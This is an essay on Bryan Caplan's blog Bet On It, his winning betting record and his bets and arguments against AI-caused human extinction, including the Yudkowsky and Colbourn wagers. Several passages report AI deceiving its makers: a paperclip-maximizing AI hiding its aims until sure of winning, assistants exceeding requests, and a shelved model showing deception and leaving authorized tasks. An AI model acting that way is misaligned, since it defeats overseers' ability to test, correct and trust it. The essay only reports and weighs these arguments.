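# Bryan Caplan's Bet On It: his doubts about AI catastrophe and his bets on AI

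## What is Bet On It, and why does Caplan bet in public?

Bet On It is the blog of Bryan Caplan, a professor of economics at George Mason University. Caplan is a libertarian who writes for both general readers and economists. In *Open Borders*, he argues that rich countries could enrich themselves and end global poverty by deregulating immigration. He argues in *Selfish Reasons to Have More Kids* that intensive parenting does little for how children turn out. Since 2007 he has challenged people who make bold forecasts to bet on them, usually for small sums, and has published the results.

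Some of Caplan's bets concern artificial intelligence. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* describes his bets against human extinction with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expects it to destroy humanity, and Greg Colbourn, who shares that fear. In *AI Bet* he wagered that AI would not get top marks on his exams, and in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that world output would neither quadruple nor halve by 2044. In this debate, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and alignment means getting an AI to pursue what its makers or users want.

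Caplan blogged at EconLog, an economics blog run by the foundation Liberty Fund, from 2005 to 2022 and wrote thousands of posts there. In his farewell to EconLog in February 2022, he announced that Bet On It would open on 1 March, hosted by the Salem Center for Policy at the University of Texas, with himself as editor and chief writer. In return, he would spend several weeks a year in Austin and help the center recruit visiting scholars. The blog began on its own website and now runs on Substack, a newsletter platform.

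It is a little less certain who backs the blog today. Caplan's *About the Blog* still calls it a project of the Salem Center, but the text is old enough to list *Build, Baby, Build*, his since-published graphic novel about deregulating housing, as work in progress. His newer faculty page, *Bryan Caplan*, also names the Salem Center as host. Carlos Carvalho, who ran the center when Caplan joined, has left to become president of the University of Austin, a different institution, according to the ASU+GSV Summit's *Carlos Carvalho*.

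### The case for betting

The blog's name refers first to Caplan's bets. The inaugural post, *What's In the Name?*, adds a second meaning, that actions speak louder than words. Its example is a London homeowner who says immigrants have ruined the city but doesn't sell his expensive house and leave. Perhaps he believes only that immigrants have made London 2% worse for him, and exaggerates because that would be dull to say. Caplan thinks public debate is full of such talk, and that politicians win power by promising what sounds good.

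Commentators can exaggerate like this without consequence. Someone who says that a policy will end in disaster, without saying when or how anyone could tell, can never be proved wrong. In a bet, the two sides must agree on a date and on what counts as winning, and sometimes they find that they don't disagree very much. Over the years, the results form a record that outsiders can use to judge whose forecasts to trust. In Bet On It's *The Silence of the Bets*, Caplan adds that frivolous thinkers so outnumber serious ones that the serious are hard to find, and that many of the frivolous would keep quiet if people were generally expected to bet. The economist Alex Tabarrok calls a bet a tax on bullshit, a line that a fellow blogger repeated on EconLog in 2013. When someone asked why advocates of betting didn't bet more, Caplan replied that getting people who are wrong to bet is "like pulling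 teeth".

Caplan had already written himself a code of conduct in *The Bettor's Oath* (EconLog, 2012), modelled on the oath of the Night's Watch in *Game of Thrones*. It commits him to bet on his words when challenged, or to refine or retract them. He must give a probability whenever anyone asks for one, and may claim certainty only about things he would stake his life on. He must state any reservations when he makes the bet. If he loses, he must pay promptly and never protest that he was "really right". If he wins, he must not shame his opponent, who in Caplan's view has more honor than people who never bet. He ends the oath by giving a 3% probability that something in it is wrong.

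Readers quickly raised objections. One pointed out that anyone who offers to bet on all his opinions will attract bets on exactly the ones that other people know are wrong. Another noted that bets can't settle many important beliefs, because those beliefs are about what would have happened under different circumstances.

Tyler Cowen, Caplan's colleague at George Mason, objected to the betting norm. He feared that an obligation to bet would act as a tax on ideas, and he suggested looking at scholars' investment portfolios to see what they really believe. Caplan replied in Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* that a portfolio bundles too many questions together, while a bet can isolate one. Holding an index fund is a bet on economic policy, the resilience of the economy and the price of risk all at once, and only to the extent that they move share prices. He granted that the norm taxes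 thinking out loud, but only for people who then refuse to back down when a listener offers constructive criticism.

### Ten dollars against one

Cowen did bet with Caplan once. In autumn 2013, the United States was still recovering from the 2008 recession, and economists disagreed about whether high unemployment was a temporary effect of the recession or a lasting change in the labor market. Cowen leaned towards lasting change. Under the terms Caplan posted on EconLog that September, Cowen would pay Caplan $10 as soon as the unemployment rate fell below 5%, if that happened before 1 September 2033. Otherwise, Caplan would pay Cowen $1 on that date. Caplan said these were the highest stakes Cowen would accept.

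These odds imply a probability at which the bet is fair to both sides. Someone who risks *a* dollars to win *b* breaks even on average when the chance of winning is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Cowen risked $10 to win $1, so he needed a 10/11 chance of winning, or about 91%, to break even. (Strictly, he needed slightly more, because he wouldn't receive his dollar until 2033.) Caplan risked $1 to win $10, so the bet was worth taking if he thought the chance of a fall below 5% was more than 1/11, or about 9%. We can therefore infer a good deal about Cowen's confidence from the terms but very little about Caplan's, since Caplan could have accepted them while expecting to lose.

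In fact he expected to win. In Bet On It's *I Win My Long-Term Unemployment Bet with Tyler*, he says that the American unemployment rate since 1948 has jumped unpredictably but then fallen by about one percentage point a year. It had peaked at 10% around January 2010, so he expected 5% by January 2015. The recovery took a year longer, and he won the twenty-year bet in less than two and a half years, when the rate fell to 4.9% in January 2016.

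Cowen agreed to pay but disputed what the result meant. In Marginal Revolution's *The employment to population ratio, revisited* (2016), he admitted that he had been wrong to rely on the unemployment rate, which leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. The share of the population with a job had recovered much less. He said the episode showed that betting on ideas locks people into positions, makes them root for an outcome, turns the result into a contest over status, and leaves the winner celebrating when he should be reexamining his premises. Cowen felt that he had won, because he was the only one of the two to discuss what he had got wrong.

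The economist Noah Smith addressed the factual part of this in Noahpinion's *Yes, the cyclicalists really won the bet* (2016). Cowen's ratio included the elderly, and the baby boomers had begun to retire just as the recession struck. Among people of working age, about 75% of the lost employment had come back. Smith concluded that Caplan had won in spirit as well as on the bet's literal terms, but he allowed that the missing quarter, a little over two million people, might prove to be lasting damage.

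Caplan answered the other objections on EconLog. He argued that bets lock people in only by making them state a position clearly, and that rooting for one side does no harm when neither bettor can affect the outcome. He agreed that a lost bet doesn't refute a theory, but said it is a reason to trust the theory, and the person who held it, somewhat less. He also thought that celebrating a won bet is less bad than the constant celebration of pundits who never say what would count as winning.

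Caplan makes the stronger case in this exchange. Cowen's own post is evidence against his position, because the bet led a prominent economist to admit publicly that he had relied on the wrong number, and the argument moved on to a better one. But Cowen is right that a bet settles only its own terms. A commenter on Caplan's reply made the related point that someone who takes 20:1 odds on something he thinks is 10% likely has made a good bet but still expects to lose it, so a loss is almost no evidence about his judgment.

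### Thirty days

The terms of a bet can differ greatly from the dispute behind it, as they did in Caplan's bet on the European Union. Mark Steyn, a Canadian conservative columnist, wrote in *America Alone* that a forecast of the EU's collapse by 2020 struck him as "rather cautious". Caplan (2008) offered to bet him $100 at even odds that no member with more than ten million people would officially withdraw before 1 January 2020. Steyn accepted within a day, as did Caplan's fellow blogger David Henderson and a reader. Steyn wanted to raise the stake to $1,000, but Caplan declined on EconLog, saying his wife would be angry.

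In June 2016 Britain voted to leave, and Steyn seemed to be declaring victory. Caplan (2016) now expected to lose but would not pay yet. He promised to pay as soon as Parliament voted for unilateral exit or the EU removed Britain as a member. This promise was looser than the original wording and could have required him to pay in March 2017, when Parliament authorized the government to give notice of withdrawal, which was arguably such a vote. But by then he had returned to the literal terms. After the American election of November 2016, he wrote that he would pay when Britain officially left "and not a minute before".

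Negotiations dragged on, the deadline passed, and Caplan claimed the win on New Year's Day 2020. Britain left at 11 p.m. on 31 January, as the English writer Sean Gabb recorded in *A Brief Word on Brexit* (2020). In EconLog's *I Win My EU Bet* (2020), Caplan said he had been lucky. He thought he had been unlucky at first, because the prime minister, David Cameron, need not have called a referendum, and then lucky three times in a row. But he also claimed some foresight, because he had expected any exit to meet obstacles and so had written "officially withdraws" into the terms. In a column that Caplan quoted with admiration, Steyn conceded that Caplan had won "fair and square". Steyn had thought the bet was about what European voters wanted, and had not considered how long governments might take to act on it.

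Some readers called the bet a draw in spirit, since the EU's second-largest economy was plainly about to leave. Others replied that the original dispute was over whether the EU would collapse, and it had not. Both are right, but the bet used a poor proxy, because one large country's departure is weak evidence of collapse. If the deadline had been a year later, Caplan would have lost the bet even though he was right that the EU would not collapse.

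### What a perfect record is worth

In April 2016, Caplan's itemized list of his bets showed nine wins, no losses and thirteen bets still open. Later tallies count only settled bets. He had twenty wins and no losses when he posted a public inventory through EconLog in January 2020, and twenty-three wins when Bet On It opened. Matthew Barnett, his opponent in the exam bet, counted twenty-four wins in a row in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024), a page on the forecasting site Metaculus, still listed no losses in March 2024. At least one of the open bets, on global temperatures, looked bad, and by one reader's account Caplan himself expected to lose it.

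Caplan puts a lot of weight on his winning streak. In Bet On It's *What a Bet Shows*, he compares a single bet to a tennis match, which the better player can lose, and a long betting record to a ranking. After his twenty-first win, he asked on EconLog what could confirm superior judgment if such a streak on so many subjects did not.

Readers have said for years that Caplan picks bets he is very likely to win and gets even odds on them. In 2016, commenters on EconLog complained that he made few bets, and only against people with extreme positions. In 2020, another commenter said he tended to bet on the status quo and that his opponents should have asked for better odds.

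A fellow blogger at EconLog reviewed Caplan's first twenty bets and would have expected him to win about sixteen, or 80%. If the bets were independent, an average chance of 80% gave him at most a 1% chance (0.8 to the twentieth power) of winning all twenty. With an average chance of 95%, he would win all twenty more than one time in three. The streak therefore rules out 50-50 guessing, but it doesn't show whether Caplan is superb at forecasting difficult questions or sensibly chooses easy ones.

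Caplan more or less accepts the description but disputes that it is a criticism. In *Why I Think I Win My Bets*, he says he starts from base rates, meaning how often something has happened in similar past cases, and treats the latest news as a distraction. He also looks for people who take hyperbole literally. Even if the propositions were easy, somebody was still willing to bet against him at even odds, and it takes skill to spot such opportunities. An even-money bet with a 95% chance of winning has an expected profit of 90 cents per dollar staked. Not all the bets were safe, either. On EconLog he reported winning a bet that European unemployment would exceed American unemployment, though he had given his opponent a head start of 1.5 percentage points and America had the higher rate when the bet began.

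Selection is another problem. *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*, a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, points out that the public hears about only some bets, and that people bet to make a point or for fun, so there may be little money from well-informed bettors on the other side. Caplan's public inventory solves part of this problem because he can't quietly drop a loss from it, but it doesn't include the bets he never offered.

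Caplan's record would be more informative if it showed the odds and included some losses. One reader asked whether he would take a bet he thought was 80/20. Another pointed out that, at equal stakes, fifty wins and ten losses earn more than twenty wins and no losses, because the net gain is forty stakes rather than twenty. But a perfect record discourages bets that might end it. After the EU bet, Caplan wrote that he had spent far too much of the previous two years checking election odds and wondering whether he could save his streak, and that he would remember this before betting again.

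## Why does Caplan doubt that AI will destroy humanity?

In March 2016, Caplan challenged people who fear some disasters but not others to explain why the ones they feared were more convincing than the ones they didn't. One disaster he thought unlikely was Unfriendly AI, Yudkowsky's name at the time for a powerful AI whose goals are harmful to humanity. Yudkowsky answered with four claims and asked Caplan which of them he denied. Caplan reprinted the full answer in *So Far*.

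### Four claims

Yudkowsky began with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI with any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. Becoming more intelligent wouldn't make it kinder, because understanding that an act is wrong doesn't by itself give anyone a motive to avoid it.

His next claim, instrumental convergence, is that AIs with very different goals would seek the same means. Suppose an AI's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could turn people's atoms into paperclips without hating them. It would also want to improve itself and control resources, and it would keep its programmers convinced that it was friendly until it was almost certain of winning.

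Yudkowsky then claimed that AIs might gain ability very quickly, get very far ahead of people, or both. He concluded that Unfriendly AI is a critical problem because AGI would by default do things we regard as harmful and could become powerful enough to do them.

Yudkowsky used three comparisons to explain why the problem would be hard to solve. Methods careful enough for a bridge will not stop a rocket from exploding, and superhuman intelligence would put far greater stress on an AI's design than engineers are used to. A probe on its way to Neptune has to work the first time, because engineers can't fetch it back and can send it new software only while its antenna works. In cryptography, an intelligent opponent searches for holes in a code, and an AI with the wrong goal might search its makers' safety measures in the same way. He thought people trying to build AGI took less care than ordinary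 bridge engineers.

He also answered the argument that technology has long made life better. If astronomers saw a giant asteroid heading for Earth, nobody would expect it to miss because living standards had always risen. He argued that what we know about causes should override a trend. He answered Caplan's original question in the same way, saying that he had a causal account of how AI would destroy everything by default but none for the other disasters on Caplan's list.

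Caplan replied point by point. He agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but found the rest of the orthogonality thesis too full of jargon to judge. He accepted instrumental convergence. He rejected rapid capability gain, at least in spirit, because he thought his colleague Robin Hanson had won a debate with Yudkowsky about it. Hanson doubts that a single AI could improve much faster than the others and take over the world. Caplan added that he would be grateful if self-driving cars arrived before his younger son was old enough to drive, which was ten years away. He also complained that almost anything is a "possibility" and asked for a probability with a date. Yudkowsky agreed that only probabilities matter, and inferred from his own plans that he was working to a horizon of 8 to 40 years. The following January, the two made the bet that Caplan (2017) announced on EconLog.

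Caplan rejected the conclusion too. He said that no species is automatically nice, including ours, so the fact that AIs aren't either is a flimsy reason to worry. Yudkowsky would need a different premise, that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. Caplan found that plausible, but only because he expected many governments to build such AIs on purpose, and he thought this no scarier than the nasty governments that already exist. The prospect of AIs playing a larger role in nuclear politics made him a little less worried, because human error and passion have played such a part in it.

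One of his readers pointed out that this fits badly with accepting instrumental convergence. If most goals lead an AI to grab resources and deceive people, programmers could make a dangerous one by accident, without help from a malevolent government. Another reader said that every large program has had bugs. He said he had always begun his own repairs by restarting the machine and restoring a backup, which can't be done with the universe.

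Caplan's answers are, strictly speaking, consistent, because instrumental convergence concerns what an AI with a goal like making paperclips would do, not how likely anyone is to build such an AI. But he also accepted that a badly made AI would hide its aims until it could win, so its makers can't count on noticing the mistake in time. Caplan therefore needs to believe either that AIs will stay too weak for such a mistake to be fatal or that makers will hardly ever make it. Yudkowsky asked him in the comments which he meant. In later posts, Caplan relies mostly on the second.

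A third reader gave each of the four claims even odds, multiplied them to get about 6%, and decided that there was probably nothing to worry about. The multiplication is doubtful because the last claim is supposed to follow from the others. Even if 6% were right, a 6% chance of everyone dying would be a serious concern.

Caplan's doubts about the speed of progress have held up poorly. Waymo's driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several American cities before his ten years were up.

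Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks the Singularity, a runaway acceleration of technology, has already started but is "wildly unevenly distributed". Aaronson still unloads his own dishwasher, but he doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again. In April, Caplan (2026) granted in *Bet On It* that AI had developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected. He didn't become more worried about extinction, so his case now depends even more on what AI's makers will build.

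### What customers want

In early 2017, the news site Vox asked 17 experts about the risks of AI. Caplan said that AI is "no more scary than the human beings behind it", because people design it to serve them, just as they breed domesticated animals to serve them. He said that AI in North Korean hands would be scary in the way that North Korean missiles are. He called scenarios in which AI turns on mankind "just paranoid".

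The economist Scott Sumner quoted this on Econlib and was not reassured. He argued that some of the people behind AI might be very bad, and that while the threat of retaliation can deter even the North Korean government, it wouldn't deter someone like the Unabomber, a terrorist who thought the Industrial Revolution was a mistake. Sumner said he would stay worried until Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and other prominent worriers changed their minds. When a commenter objected that none of them worked on AI, Sumner replied that he would expect people in the field to be calm even if there were hidden dangers.

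Sumner's point about terrorists applies even if Caplan is right that AI will always do what its owner wants, because such an AI would make a murderous owner much more dangerous. Caplan offered something like an answer several years later, in Bet On It's *AGI Will Be Just Like Subservience Except*. The post seems to date from about April 2025, since its readers were discussing that month's American tariffs and the new forecast *AI 2027*. *Subservience* is a film about a household robot, Alice, who starts killing people. Caplan thinks that manufacturers, afraid of bad publicity and regulators, would make ordinary robots refuse to hurt anyone. A robot whose owner told it to murder an enemy might even call the police. But such a robot has to judge which orders to refuse, which is harder to design than plain obedience.

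Caplan finds the film's world broadly realistic, apart from Alice. In it, millions of robots build skyscrapers, look after children and perform surgery without trouble. He expects real AGIs to serve their owners in the same way, because virtually all customers want that and makers will design AGIs to do it. He thinks AGIs may break or fail to cope with unfamiliar situations, but won't develop desires that annoy their owners.

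Alice, the robot in the film, goes wrong for two trivial reasons. Her owner restarts her so that she can forget *Casablanca* and watch it with him afresh, and his wife tells her that the best way to help people is sometimes to ignore what they say they want. Caplan objects that if this were enough, robots would be going on rampages all the time. He's right about the film, because a fault that such ordinary events can set off would show up early and the manufacturer would have to fix it. But his friends who fear AGI worry about faults that don't show up early. Caplan admits that he has no new argument to calm them, and offers to bet instead.

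The best reply came from a reader who questioned Caplan's phrase about what robots are designed to do, since an AI designed to be obedient may not turn out that way. The reader compared it to teaching values to a child, and reminded Caplan of his own many examples of socialists who absorbed ordinary ideas of fairness and equality and turned them into something monstrous. This is a serious objection, and its logic should be familiar to an economist. Customers' wishes explain what firms will try to make, but they don't show that firms know how to make it. For example, people have long wanted a cure for the common cold, but no firm has developed one.

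Another reader questioned the demand for obedience, arguing that buyers also want ability and will give up some of one for the other, just as a chief executive may hire a talented but headstrong manager for fear of losing to competitors. AI companies can raise ability by making models larger and finding more data. The reader, who programs with AI assistants, saw no similar improvement in obedience and said the assistants often went beyond what he had asked for.

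OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026 but shelved, supports both sides. According to Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI had every commercial reason to make an obedient model and failed, but it also chose not to sell the model, as Caplan would have predicted. The incentive he describes is real, and here it worked through tests that OpenAI ran on a model it had already trained. Such tests give less protection against an AI that hides its aims, as Caplan agreed a paperclip maximizer would.

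### Docile ems

Caplan had already used the same premise against Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* came out in 2016. An em is a software copy of a particular human brain. In the future Hanson describes, ems do nearly all the work, and biological humans retire on their investments. Ems run so fast that they experience thousands of years in one calendar year.

Hanson says Caplan doesn't think robots can be conscious. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (Bet On It), Caplan objected that Hanson claims to set aside the philosophy of mind but writes as if ems were as human as his readers. Caplan estimated in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (Bet On It) that biological humans get about 2% of the book, when a truly agnostic author would have given them about half. Hanson defended this balance in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, arguing that very little happens to biological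 humans in the period the book describes.

Caplan called this bizarre in his rejoinder on Econlib. On Hanson's own account, these people become fabulously rich almost overnight. Caplan asked how many children they would have and what would happen to religion and politics. He saw no more reason to pity them for being out of work than to pity General Motors' majority shareholders for not assembling cars. He has a point even if ems are conscious, since most readers will want to know what happens to people like themselves.

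The dispute over whether ems would be docile matters more for AI risk. Caplan expected employers to copy the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with little private life, and to treat the copies as slaves. *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, quotes his reasoning that most people wouldn't see ems as human, so the law wouldn't either, and how ems lived would depend on their makers' self-interest. In 2016, he predicted on Econlib that we would treat ems much as we treat videogame characters.

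He also argued on Bet On It that when workers can't resist and the law doesn't protect them, the only selfish reason not to enslave them is that an owner can't tell how much they are able to do. With ems, he said, the owner could find out by making a few dozen copies, threatening them with death and seeing what they achieved. The owner could then demand the same from every other copy on pain of torture. Caplan saw little danger of revolt, because owners would breed ems for docility, as farmers breed animals.

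Hanson replied that most people in history have not been slaves, and that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work. He added that the first brain scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or die against their will. Caplan pointed to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution and built a bomb quickly. He also said the research on motivation covers workers who are free to quit. His point about the research is a fair criticism of Hanson's evidence, but the Soviet scientists are only one example, which is weak support for a claim about a whole economy.

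Hanson then challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book. Caplan concluded that 80% of what he checked was wrong. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson excluded four items as misreadings or quibbles and counted 12 disagreements among the remaining 19, or 63%. Half of those came from Caplan's belief that ems would be robot-like, and without them the figure would be 31%. Hanson said the most productive people he knew were nothing like robots, and asked Caplan to name some who were.

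Caplan thought that some kinds of ems could be dangerous. He calculated that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance in a single human year would be about 40%, which implies roughly a hundred generations a year. He predicted that the seizure would happen "with fire and blood" if Hanson's picture were right. Hanson said he had offered only a reasonable hope. After the two debated in October 2016, he explained on Econlib (2016) that he had meant to put the chance of ems exterminating mankind within a year at no more than 30%.

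So Caplan agrees that fast, capable minds with wishes of their own could well destroy us. He is calm about ems only because he expects their makers to select docile ones, just as he is calm about household robots because he expects manufacturers to design obedient ones. This expectation is more plausible for ems than for AI, because em makers would choose among people whose characters they already knew, while an AI company has to train a character and then find out what it has made. Even for ems, the expectation fits awkwardly with the torture, since an em that was content to serve wouldn't need threats, and one that works only from fear has a reason to want its owner gone.

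The two economists also disagreed about how fast an em economy would grow. Hanson estimated that it would double every month. Caplan replied that zoning, scarce resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks would prevent this, and that he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate. He gave ems a 1% chance of emerging within a century, and said that if they did, one in a million would be a generous estimate of the chance of monthly doubling. Hanson answered that people could have made the same argument against farming and industry, each of which raised the growth rate more than fiftyfold. Caplan called his view common-sense skepticism, and said that everyone should scoff at predictions of huge changes unless the evidence is overwhelming.

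### "Bah"

He later made that attitude into a general rule, which he shortens to "Bah!" In Bet On It's *The Philosophy of Bah*, Caplan describes how, as a student, he was nearly paralyzed by demands to prove that the external world exists. The philosopher Michael Huemer convinced him that a proof should move from more obvious propositions to less obvious ones, so it makes no sense to demand a proof of the most obvious ones. And if a valid argument leads to a plainly false conclusion, at least one of its premises must be false, even if we can't say which.

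He extends the rule to miracles, following David Hume, who asked whether it would be more miraculous for a dead man to rise or for the witness to be mistaken. He then extends it to "secular miracles" such as alien visitation and AI annihilation. He says these are not quite as absurd as religious miracles, but that the wise response is still that of doubting Thomas, who wouldn't believe in the resurrection until he had put his finger into the nail marks.

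The rule lets Caplan reject Yudkowsky's conclusion without finding the mistake, but it adds no evidence against any of the four claims. It also explains why faster AI progress hasn't changed his mind. In his April 2026 post, Caplan dismisses AI-driven extinction with "Bah!" and a link to this essay.

Readers of Bet On It objected that it once seemed obvious that the Earth was flat, and ridiculous that humans were descended from apes. One reader defended Caplan by saying that people gave up such beliefs only when they found something even more obvious to replace them. But if so, what seems obvious depends on what someone has already learned, so it can't excuse refusing to look into the question. Others objected to the word "miracle", since an AI that killed everyone would break no law of physics. Hume's argument against miracles depends on the uniform experience that dead men stay dead, and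 nobody has comparable experience of machines more intelligent than people.

Caplan estimates that at least 95% of new technologies greatly overpromise and underdeliver. That is a reason to doubt forecasts of what AI will do, but it is much weaker evidence about the danger from an AI that does deliver. And as one reader noted, anyone who asks how often the world has ended will always get the answer zero, however dangerous the technology. Doubting Thomas could wait for his proof at no risk to himself, but if Yudkowsky is right about how an Unfriendly AI would behave, proof of that kind would come too late to help.

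## How do the end-of-the-world bets work, and what can they show?

An ordinary bet on human extinction can't work, because the pessimist can't gain from it. He pays if the world survives, and if it doesn't, nobody is left to pay or collect. Even someone who is sure of disaster should turn such a bet down, so we can't infer what he believes from his refusal.

Caplan avoids this problem by having the optimist pay first. If the world ends, the pessimist has had extra money to spend beforehand. If it survives, the pessimist pays back more than he received.

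Yudkowsky had proposed something similar in 2007. Maxwell, in *Less Wrong/2007 Articles/Summaries*, describes one person who expects the apocalypse in 2020 and another who expects it in 2030. The second pays the first X dollars a year until 2020 and then, if the world still exists, receives 2X dollars a year until 2030. Yudkowsky thought a market in such contracts might show society when to expect the end, but he later realized that it wouldn't work. People already trade money now for money later when they take out loans, so the prices would mostly reflect interest rates. His bet with Caplan has the same weakness.

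### What Caplan and Yudkowsky agreed

In January 2017, Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100. If nonaligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation. Caplan's post *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the full terms, which Yudkowsky wrote. If the official price index disappears or becomes unreliable, the two will agree on another measure, so that Caplan still gets back twice what he paid.

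Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". Yudkowsky wins only if there are none and an AGI outside human control is using most of the resources humanity could have had in space for things of little human value. Survivors in a bunker or software copies of people wouldn't be enough for Caplan to win. If everyone seems to be alive and nobody knows of any AGI, Yudkowsky can't claim that the world is a simulation or that an AGI is deceiving us.

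Another clause covers deliberate destruction. If someone who controls an AGI uses it to end the world in a specific way he wanted, Caplan wins. If someone merely builds an AGI and turns it loose because he thinks that's a great idea, Yudkowsky wins. The clause matches their disagreement, since Caplan fears bad people more than bad machines, but it has no financial value. Caplan said he would gladly have bet at the same odds on the world ending from any cause, because he couldn't collect in any case.

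The debt passes to heirs on both sides. Whoever inherits from Yudkowsky takes it on only if the inheritance is worth more than $200.

Yudkowsky also required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly prefers the world not to be destroyed and was trying to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities" to save it. In a comment on Caplan's original post, Yudkowsky explained the joke. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, one that the program AlphaGo wouldn't beat the Go champion Lee Sedol and one that Donald Trump wouldn't win the presidency. Caplan had won all of his bets, including one that Trump wouldn't concede the election by a certain Saturday, so Yudkowsky looked for a bet that would be worth having Caplan win. He stressed that the bet didn't necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance", though he added that survival to 2030 had felt like the most he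 could reasonably ask for.

As one reader remarked, it is hard to infer much about the beliefs of a bettor who plainly wants to lose.

### A loan at 5.5%

Money has to grow by about 5.5% a year to double in 13 years. The repayment is adjusted for inflation, so this is a real interest rate, meaning the rate after subtracting inflation.

We can work out what chance of doom would make the terms fair. Let *r* be the real return that $100 could earn elsewhere and *p* the chance that AI ends the world before 2030. After 13 years, $100 would grow to $100 × (1 + *r*)^13. The expected repayment is $200 × (1 − *p*), because Yudkowsky pays only if the world survives. The two amounts are equal when

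*p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)^13 / 2.

A bettor should prefer Yudkowsky's side if they think doom is more likely than the break-even chance, and Caplan's if they think it is less likely. If money invested elsewhere earns nothing, the break-even chance is 50%. It falls to about 35% at a real return of 2%, to 6% at 5%, and to nearly zero at 5.5%.

This calculation assumes that both men care only about their average gain and that Yudkowsky will certainly pay if he loses. It also makes the doubtful assumption that they could enjoy the money, and anything it earned, even if the world ended. If Caplan had put his $100 in a fund instead, the end of the world would have wiped out the fund too. He would have nothing in that case whether he bet or not, so he need only compare what the two choices pay if the world survives. The bet pays more whenever the fund earns less than 5.5%, however likely doom is.

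That is why Caplan calls it primarily a bet that real interest rates stay below 5.5%. He thought a rise to that level was highly unlikely, but vastly more likely than Yudkowsky's doomsday.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue, however, that the prospect of transformative AI, aligned or not, should raise real interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon, or dead, have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more. In one of their examples, a rise in economic growth from 2% to 30% a year, if everyone knew it was coming, would raise real rates from 3% to 31%. Real rates in their historical data have never gone above 5%. If AI makes the world rich without killing anyone, Caplan will win his bet but could still earn less than if he had invested the $100.

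Sumner asked under Caplan's post how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. If Yudkowsky could borrow from a bank at a real rate below 5.5%, the bank loan would be the better deal whatever the probability of doom. If he couldn't, Caplan was offering him cheap credit, which he might have wanted even if he didn't expect the world to end. Sumner's own answer was that the bet is really about putting two prominent people on record, not about the money.

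Unlike a bank, Caplan has no credit check. Another reader thought the chance that both sides would remember the bet and bother to settle it mattered more than anything else in the terms. A third suspected that Yudkowsky's creditworthiness depended on how devoted he was to his theory, because someone who expects the world to end has little reason to keep money for his creditors. The lender goes unpaid whether the world ends or the borrower defaults, so the break-even figure is the chance that either happens.

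### Colbourn's two bets

Nobody else took Caplan's offer for nine years. Then, on 21 April 2026, Caplan (2026) announced that he had paid $250 to Greg Colbourn, whose name he spells "Colburn". If the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030, Colbourn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation. Caplan points out that this time he will double his money in less than four years. He adds that, because AI has developed so fast since 2017, a pessimist should find it even easier than before to foresee Caplan losing.

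Colbourn had already made a much larger bet, which Vasco Grilo describes in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024). Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they must transfer €20,000, adjusted for American inflation, to Grilo or an organization of his choice in January 2028. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year. Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom.

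| | Caplan and Yudkowsky | Grilo and Colbourn | Caplan and Colbourn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid in advance | $100 | €10,000 | $250 |
| Repaid, before inflation adjustment | $200 | €20,000 | $500 |
| World must survive to | 1 January 2030 | end of 2027 | 1 January 2030 |
| Real return to the optimist | 5.5% a year | 20.8% a year | 20.6% a year |
| Break-even chance of doom if money elsewhere earns 2% | 35% | 46% | 46% |

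Colbourn's bets are therefore better evidence of pessimism than Yudkowsky's. Few people would choose to borrow at a real rate of over 20% if they expected to repay.

But he has reasons besides fear of doom. He told readers of Grilo's post that he bet mainly to show he meant what he said, and that money for PauseAI in 2024 would do more good than nearly twice as much at the end of 2027. He hoped his investments would more than double if the world survived. He also had no stable income, so banks wouldn't lend to him, and he was paying about 10% on a loan secured by cryptocurrency. One critic replied that he could have borrowed €10,000 at a high rate, given it to PauseAI and repaid only about €15,000.

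Grilo worried about Colbourn defaulting, not about the world ending. Global shares had returned 5% a year after inflation since 1900, so he calculated that the bet was worth making if he expected to get at least 60% of the money owed to him. Colbourn looked into offering his house as security but heard that such a contract probably couldn't be enforced.

He had been willing to bet as much as $250,000, a thousand times what Caplan later staked with him. Several people in the discussion wanted to bet against him, some for up to six figures. The obstacle was finding a way to guarantee that he would pay, so the small size of these bets is not good evidence that pessimists lack conviction.

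### If the world is still here in 2030

Caplan can win both of his bets even if the world has gone badly wrong. A reader observed in 2017 that even a nuclear war started by an AI wouldn't kill everyone. Caplan would also win if an AI took power but left people alive. His winning would show that AI had not exterminated us by a certain date, which is a much weaker claim than his view that AI won't turn on mankind.

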